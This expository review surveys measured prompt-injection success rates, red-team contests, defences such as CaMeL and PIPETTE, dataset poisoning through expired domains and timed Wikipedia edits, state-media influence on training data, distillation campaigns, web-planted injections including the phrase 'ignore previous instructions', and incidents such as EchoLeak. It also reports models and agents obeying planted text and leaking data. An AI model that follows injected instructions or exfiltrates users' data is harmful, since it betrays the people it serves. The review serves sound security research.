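The models in both contests are now old, and AI companies publish rates for newer ones. The table gives figures from Anthropic, reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and from OpenAI, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). All the figures are for attacks that plant text in material the model reads.

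| Model | Who reported it | Date | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | July 2026 | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | August 2026 | 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | October 2026 | 2.87% |

For instructions typed by the user, OpenAI's rates were much lower, at about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% for GPT-6 Sol. The two companies used different attacks and counted attempts differently, so their figures cannot be used to rank the models. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages apply to its test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in a product. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on the benchmark it used for Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems to resist the attacks in most tests. The security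 company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on that model.

Models have improved against known attacks. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from their contest, and in 2025 a single attempt made models break policy in 20% to 60% of the benchmark's scenarios. In April 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, that model's rate was 0.1% on one attempt and still near zero within 100 attempts. Safeguards around the model also help. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

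A low score on a fixed set of attacks can still mislead, as it did with defences for image classifiers. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test an automatic mode of its coding agent on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and the firm recorded no successful attacks. Even if the 720 runs had been independent, this result would suggest only that similar attacks succeed less than about 0.4% of the time. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this agent and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

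### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Companies often train agents on successful injections found by automated tools, much as image researchers train classifiers on adversarial examples. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool that finds more attacks provides better training data. They used two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train a language model by rewarding it when an injection works. On 560 practice tasks with the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

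The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B to resist each collection. One method rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without following the injection, and the other made it imitate recorded good behaviour. Next they tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The table shows how many of these tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for a new tool that He and colleagues designed.

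| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Agents trained on PISmith's larger collections of attacks were easier to hijack than those trained on RL-Hammer's in three of the four cases. But only one of the differences, 19 versus 11, is larger than two tasks, and even that could be partly chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. Both sets of agents were trained, so the comparison does not show that training on more attacks is worse than no training.

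He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. A tool that has found one working trick can keep earning rewards by using it on task after task. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's designers found that their tool could earn a bonus for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore use only a few distinct tricks.

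To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic tricks. They scored from 0 to 1 how well these tricks explained attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in the search. The score for PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for new tricks, reached about 0.60. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen3-4B) and produced the most robust agents in all four cases, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The link between variety and robustness is plausible but unproven, because the collections differed in other ways and nobody has compared the scores with human judgements.

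### What the contest rules reward

Contestants have a similar reason to repeat attacks that work if prizes depend on the number of successes, as some prizes did in the 2025 competition. Its 62,000 successes therefore do not represent 62,000 separate weaknesses. A few skilled participants also strongly influenced the results of the second contest. A model might look robust because those people spent their time attacking other models, although Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of people attacking a model and the success rate of those attacks.

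Participants in the second contest saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action the agent had to take, which made some things easier than they would be for a criminal. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn, though an attacker who could respond to the agent over several turns might do better. AI companies sponsored both contests, and several helped design the scenarios of the second, but participants did not know which model they were attacking. Unlike criminals, who choose targets for money or data, the volunteers attacked scenarios that the organisers gave them.

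### Limiting what an agent can do

If a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, the program around it can limit the damage. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: an agent's powers should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have only the tools that a stranger should be allowed to control, however persuasive the email.

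A system called CaMeL applies a similar idea by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. For the soup recipe, the plan would be to open the page, have the second model pick out the ingredients, and add them to the list. A sentence on the page about sending an email would have no effect because the plan does not include sending one. The site's owner could still get biscuits onto the list by naming them as an ingredient, since the plan takes its data from the page.

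This protection makes an agent less useful when the right next step depends on what it reads. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, nobody can write the full plan before opening the list. He et al. measured this loss of usefulness on Qwen3-4B, using ready-made attacks on everyday tasks such as banking and travel. PromptGuard, also in the table, is a filter that discards any material it flags, including the parts the user needs.

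| Defence | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and it did best on every measure. But when attackers could revise their text over about 250 attempts, they hijacked agents with this training on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The stronger test by He and colleagues did not include CaMeL, which relies less on the model's judgement. CaMeL's effect on task completion may also be different for frontier models, since Qwen3-4B fails more than a third of these tasks without any attack or defence. On Llama-8B, CaMeL raised the share of tasks completed without an attack from 40.2% to 41.2%.

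### Planting text to stop attackers' agents

Agents that criminals use to break into networks have the same weakness, because they also have to read text that someone else controls. Rehberger says in Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* that untrusted data influences the output as soon as it enters a query, and this also applies to criminals' agents.

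Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a July test of a defence that uses models' refusals to stop attacks. Tracebit, a security company, built an imitation corporate cloud account and put a decoy password in it. The decoy contained a short text on a subject that the model or its provider refuses to handle, so an agent that opened it was likely to stop. Agents using five leading models tried to take over the account in 152 runs, some with the decoy and some without. They gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without the decoy and 5% with it, and completed at least one of ten possible attacks in 91% of runs without it and 15% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Every agent that completed an attack in the protected account also opened the decoy, which alerted the defenders.

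Tracebit sells decoys of this kind, and the agents in its test had no warning of them. The company did not test models stripped of their safety training, which might carry on after reading the text, and it expects attackers to adapt. The text could also stop a customer's own agents if they opened the decoy. Tracebit suggests choosing text that stops other models but not the ones the customer uses, though this would leave the customer exposed to an attacker who uses the same model.

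## Measurements of systems in public use

The contests and Tracebit's test used simulated tools and imitation accounts. A real product has other parts around its model, such as memory and filters, which may stop an attack or make it worse. Some researchers therefore attack commercial products, examine attacks that criminals have carried out, or count the traces that attackers leave on the public web.

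### Stickers on road signs

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The model they were attacking classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. But they had full access to the model, which was built for research and not used in any car on sale.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried attacks of this kind on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They did not know how the cars' software worked, so they computed the stickers on two open detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. Some of the cars recognise only stop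 signs or only speed limits, which left five pairings of car and sign. With three methods and two detectors, this made 30 tests. The researchers drove each test three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 tests, the attack failed on every drive. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the designers of the three methods had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. In the other two tests, the attack hid a stop sign from the same car on every drive. One of these tests used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, although its designers had used it successfully on an unnamed commercial car.

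Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a design feature they call spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. To show this, the researchers let a stationary car see a sign for one second, hid the sign for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign.

Laboratory studies usually report the average share of video frames in which an attack works, which can overstate how well it works against a car that remembers signs it has already detected. Suppose a car gets ten independent looks at a sign, and a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time. The average success rate is 90%, but the sticker hides the sign from all ten looks only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, and the car needs to detect the sign only once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published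 results with this memory included, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with white-box access.

The same feature helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign, because the car stores even a single wrong detection. If each look has a 10% chance of producing a wrong detection, ten looks give the attacker a 65% chance of getting at least one. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the road, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions.

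Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because all six attacks failed on the fourth car, which had no such memory, while the car that missed the stop signs did have it. The commercial detectors may differ too much from the open ones for most attacks to transfer. Each test consisted of only three drives, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this assumes that every car of a brand behaves like the one model they tested. The results confirm that a sticker can reliably defeat a commercial system, but they also show that published success rates are a poor guide to how many cars are at risk.

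### Simple tricks against deployed detectors

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and some security companies use image-recognition models to spot them. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had got past one such commercial detector. The criminals had used simple methods, such as blurring or cropping a logo or changing the style of the company's name. These changes exploit input sensitivity, as computed perturbations do, but require only basic image-editing skills. They can be visible, because the page only has to convince a hurried reader.

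*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives reasons to expect the same in network intrusion detection, where a model looks for break-ins in network traffic. An outsider cannot see the model's gradients and has no convenient way to send the model test queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot adjust each one freely, as in an image. Making small, blind changes to the traffic requires neither gradients nor test queries.

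This evidence supports the judgement of Evtimov and colleagues, based on Microsoft's systems, that crude attacks are more likely than finely computed ones. It is weaker evidence that computed attacks are harmless, because investigators can examine only the evasions that somebody noticed, and the altered file or page may not reveal how the attacker found the change. Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose changes to a file, but the paper suggests that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best.

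### Expired domains and timed edits

The poisoning experiments described earlier started with training data that was already poisoned. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, examines whether an outsider could poison ten popular datasets.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because copyright, privacy and cost discourage their maintainers from distributing the images. Each developer who uses such a list downloads the images separately. Some of the domains in these addresses have since expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what later developers download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

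The other method depends on timing. Developers often train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, and an attacker can predict roughly when the copying program will reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then goes into the copy, even if a volunteer reverses it on the live site minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned about 6.5% of articles this way.

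Dataset maintainers can block the first method by publishing a fingerprint of each image, a short code that changes if the image does. Carlini and colleagues added this check to the most popular downloading program, and several maintainers adopted it, but it also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized. For timed edits, Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in random order, or waiting before using new edits and applying any reversals that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Neither defence helps if the material was already malicious when the maintainer first collected it.

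The study shows that an attack was possible and cheap, but the researchers knew of none that had been carried out on a dataset of this size. Whether 0.01% would be enough depends on the behaviour the attacker wants to plant, as the gibberish and agent backdoors showed.

### State media in training data

A government that publishes large amounts of text can influence training data without buying domains or timing edits. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. They compared it with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that promotes official ideology. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the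 number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that removed those sites would miss most of them.

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect, so the scripts account for only part of the change.

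Waight and colleagues could not alter the training data of commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in two languages. In a blinded evaluation, nine annotators rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models also gave more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language. Languages differ in many other ways, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone. They think the influence has so far been unintentional. If so, data dependence can change what commercial models tell people even when nobody is attacking the models.

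The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, may be a deliberate attempt to do the same. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive contains about 2 billion items, so these pages are a tiny share of it, though they could be a large share of the text on an obscure subject.

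An archived page does not necessarily reach a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, and the model continued it almost word for word. The same test recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Common Crawl archived little from a group of pro-Chinese sites, because their articles appear only after a browser runs a script, which its crawler does not do. DFRLab could not test for Pravda articles because most are newer than the model.

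DFRLab cites, as a reason for alarm, the finding that 250 documents can poison a model. But that backdoor depended on a rare trigger, which clean text did not contradict, whereas a false claim about Ukraine usually has to compete with accurate reports on the same subject.

### Why audits of chatbots disagree

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or because its search tool has just found it on a website. Most audits record only the answer, which has led to a dispute about what the audits show.

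*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports an audit of ten leading chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The audit tested the chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. They repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers and, according to The Decoder, refuted them in 48.2%.

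Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times each in Britain and in Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, and only four of those used the site to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came in answers to very specific questions on subjects that major news outlets had not covered, a gap in reliable coverage that the researchers call a data void. They argue that successful manipulation would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing the full set, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

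The pattern of citations does not rule out manipulation. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to publish on subjects that nobody else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create such a data void on purpose. Lawfare describes both accidental exposure and deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. The Alyukov study is also small, and its 416 answers are far from independent because they come from only 13 questions.

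Audits from 2026 have not settled how often chatbots repeat pro-Russian claims. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA* reports that NewsGuard tested chatbots on five Pravda stories in January, and they repeated the stories as true in half of cases. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a July study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, 31% used its claims without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

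For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. The table uses the 20% and 34% figures.

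| Audit | Questions about | Answers that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 (Sadeghi and Blachez) | 15 Pravda stories | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 narrow and widely debunked claims | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 (Pplware) | Five Pravda stories | 50% |
| Demos, July 2026 (InternetUA) | Claims from one Russian organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 | Subjects with little coverage | About 20% |
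| GDI, October 2026, Mistral Large | Subjects with little coverage | About 34% |

The rise from 33% to 50% does not show that chatbots got worse, because the auditors chose different claims, models and wording. Chatbots did better in other tests in 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that they did surprisingly well on 30 questions developed with NewsGuard, though some AI summaries in search engines did less well. When the German broadcaster NDR asked 30 questions, chatbots cited the Pravda network in answer to only two, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. In late April, NewsGuard found that the free version of Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in response to 3 of 20 prompts of the kind that ordinary users write.

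A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. In a test that Pplware describes, journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot whether a Danish student had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school. Copilot correctly called the story false in English and French, but said it was true in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. An audit in English alone can therefore miss many such errors.

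Many of the claims are too recent to have been in the models' training data. GDI, for example, asked about the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village that Russian state media had reported only weeks earlier. Answers about such claims must come from search, and a company can block a website from search results without retraining the model. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. However, about as many answers agreed with the claim in both conditions (10 in one and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites had repeated it. GDI still recommends such lists, although there was no sign in its small test that they make answers more accurate.

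The audits therefore confirm that publishing false claims can change what chatbots tell people about neglected subjects. They are not evidence that anyone has poisoned the models themselves.

### Copying campaigns

Laboratory work on model extraction showed that an imitator can gain real ability from another model's answers, especially if they include the reasoning. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using this method, known as distillation, to copy Claude on a large scale. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

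Google had reported similar attempts on Gemini earlier that month. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make the model reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary.

Both companies have an interest in the matter because they compete with the firms that might copy them, and only they can see the records that would link an account to a particular company. Distillation is also a normal way to make smaller models, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic objects that these companies broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions. Fortune (2026) discusses how hard it is to distinguish such conduct from standard industry practice.

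Even if the counts are accurate, they measure attempts to copy a model, not how much of the material the companies trained on or how much their models improved. Anthropic's total is 20 times the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek needed to pass much of its own reasoning model's ability to smaller models, so the volume is at least large enough to be useful.

### Hidden instructions on the web

Attackers have to publish the text of a prompt injection, so anyone can search for it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses that Common Crawl collected in October 2025 for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches because many were on pages that only discussed prompt injection. Google had the same difficulty when it searched Common Crawl.

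They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, since one site owner can add the same text to thousands of pages. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The next table shows the apparent purposes of the injections. An injection can have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
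|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it output random numbers | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing writing or personal details | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Many of the people who placed the injections were defending their own sites against programs that collect text without permission. Clear attempts at theft were very rare, although 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The injections also tend to stay in place. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

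Google's search for prompt injections on the web found a similar mixture, which SecurityWeek lists as pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine promotion, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google saw a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's description of pages with commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, which Google considers unlikely to work.

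These counts are a lower limit. A search for known English phrases misses attacks in other languages or in new wording, and a site can hide an injection from crawlers by showing it only to AI agents. Common Crawl also contains no private email, through which an attacker might reach an agent with access to someone's files.

Khodayari and colleagues separately measured how often the injections succeeded. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text did so most often, in 8% of runs, while commercial models of undisclosed size did so in 5 of 800 runs. Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the signs that a sentence was hidden on the page. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when models received the raw response from the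 website, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error because the page was too long. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

These results confirm that injections written by ordinary site owners sometimes work, though most are much cruder than the attacks in the contests. But a model that only summarises can do no worse than give a bad summary, and the researchers did not test complete agents with tools. A count of web pages also cannot show how many agents have read an injection and acted on it.

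## Incident reports and surveys of practitioners

Road tests, web searches and audits can show that a product has a weakness, but they rarely show who has exploited it, why, or what the victims lost. That information comes mainly from reports of particular events. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 edition contains 68 case studies. MITRE labels 50 of them exercises, in which researchers demonstrated an attack, and 18 incidents.

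Some "incidents" are not crimes. One of the 18 incidents is a badly configured server at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, and the only intruders named are security researchers. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, also uses "incidents" for cases involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own devices. All four OpenClaw cases in the catalogue are exercises. In one, a researcher published an add-on containing a harmless prompt injection, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours.

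### Tay, a chatbot that learned from strangers

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up language from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Tay was soon praising Hitler, which MITRE attributes to users of the message board 4chan, who exploited Tay's data dependence by flooding it with racist and abusive messages. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

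An ordinary design mistake made the attack easier. Anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever they said (CNN, 2016). Those posts are not evidence of poisoning, because a program that learned nothing could also repeat text. The evidence for poisoning is that Tay also abused users who had not provoked it. MITRE describes such cases but does not say how many there were. The attackers seem to have wanted to embarrass Microsoft, and there is no sign that they made money.

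### Two frauds against identity checks

According to MITRE, two people began deceiving the Shanghai tax office's face-recognition system for money in 2018. They bought personal details and sharp photographs on an online black market, turned the photographs into videos of blinking faces, and fed the videos to the system through an app that imitates a phone's camera. This let them open accounts in other people's names and send invoices from a shell company.

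The system matched each face to the right name but failed to detect that no live person was in front of the camera. This may have been distributional brittleness, if the liveness check had never been trained on videos like these, but the software also accepted pictures from a fake camera, which was an ordinary flaw.

The size of the loss is uncertain. MITRE says the pair collected $77 million. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* gives an alleged 500 million yuan, a figure that came to it through two other newspapers. These accounts do not explain whether the sum is the face value of the fake invoices, the criminals' profit or the government's loss, and the face value can be much larger than the other two.

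The evidence is stronger for a later fraud in California. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit. He obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. Applicants had to prove their identity through ID.me, a company that compared a selfie with the photograph on the licence, so he wore the matching wig for each selfie. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid at least $3.4 million. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

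The face comparison was again correct, because the same man appeared in both pictures, but ID.me's process failed to detect that the licences were forged. The case does not clearly illustrate any of the four properties, since a good forgery looks like a genuine licence and the check may not have been accurate enough. The fraud also depended on stolen personal data, and the man needed no knowledge of the model.

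### Three flaws that researchers demonstrated

In 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's antivirus program, which used a neural network to recognise malicious files. Skylight added text from a video game to the end of malicious files, much as a spammer might add polite words to an email. SC Media reports that one hacking tool's score rose from −852 to +999, on a scale from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign).

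Cylance's model was sensitive to a small addition, and its designers had made the problem worse by marking the game's files as safe, perhaps to avoid false alarms. MITRE adds that a second model could overrule the main one by classifying a file as good, and that a detailed logging option helped Skylight work out which features raised the score.

Estimates of how often the bypass worked vary by tester. Skylight reported that it worked on all of the ten leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. CERT/CC judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

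Skylight published its findings on 18 July without warning Cylance first, as Loeb (2019) noted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance released a patch three days later and called the flaw "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the specific strings Skylight used but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised customers to keep other layers of detection. It reported no criminal use of the bypass.

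Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents, had a flaw called EchoLeak that could have exposed a company's confidential files. Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an email containing a prompt injection, and Copilot might retrieve that email while answering a later question. Copilot would then gather private data and send it out as part of a web address, even if the user never opened the email or clicked on anything.

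The attack depended on the system's design as well as the model's sensitivity to planted text. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, blames a design that combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these three features would have prevented the theft, even if the model obeyed the email. Willison had seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

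Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by 11 June. Microsoft rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw's public record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because victims have little to notice in an attack that requires no action from them.

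In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days. The first attack depended on an ordinary programming error, although Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that all four share one flaw. Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks. Manifold Security found that the assistant did not check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could fake one with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would carry out the task, because the request would seem to come from the user. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

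### The routes that attackers took

The table sorts the 18 incidents in MITRE's catalogue by what the attacker did. The categories are rough because some attackers combined methods.

| What the attacker did | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Used an ordinary security weakness, such as a stolen password or a malicious software package | 7 |
| Fooled a detector or identity check, tried to, or sold a tool for doing so | 5 |
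| Fed misleading data to a system that learned from it | 2 |
| Used an AI service as part of malware | 2 |
| Copied a model through its answers | 1 |
| Got past a model's safeguards | 1 |

In the nine incidents in the first and fourth rows, the attacker did not need to exploit any weakness in what a model had learned. In July 2025, for example, someone used an access token with excessive permissions to change the code of Amazon's programming assistant. The new code contained instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included it in an official release four days later, but says a syntax error stopped it from running. MITRE's account does not establish whether the person wanted the code to run or made the error on purpose.

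Another attacker did get hold of private email, by publishing a software package that posed as the official link between AI agents and Postmark, an email delivery service. The first versions worked normally. Once the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that secretly sent them a copy of every email sent through it. Such a package could harm people who have never used an AI agent but receive email from someone who does.

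Stolen passwords can also give criminals free use of expensive models. The security company Sysdig found criminals selling access to models through other people's cloud accounts, and estimated that this could cost an account's owner up to $46,000 a day. A group called Storm-2139 combined stolen login details with tools for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Its customers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, and Microsoft sued the group.

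Some real attackers target the model. In 2025 Check Point found malware containing a message that instructed AI analysis tools to report the file as safe, but it did not work on the models Check Point tested. In an earlier case, someone flooded a site where security companies share malware with altered copies of one ransomware program. Several companies' products then classified these files as ransomware, although most of the copies would not run. This looks like deliberate poisoning, but nobody has identified the attacker or the motive.

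These cases show which methods people choose when they have a goal and can use any means. A researcher studying adversarial examples has already chosen to attack the model, whereas a thief only wants money or data. The California fraudster used wigs and forged cards, and the Shanghai pair used cheap phones. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts at a 2022 workshop expected attacks to be most common where defeating a model brings clear financial or strategic benefits. The two frauds fit that expectation. The easiest route may change as companies close ordinary security gaps or give AI agents more power, so the current mix of attacks is not a reliable guide to future ones.

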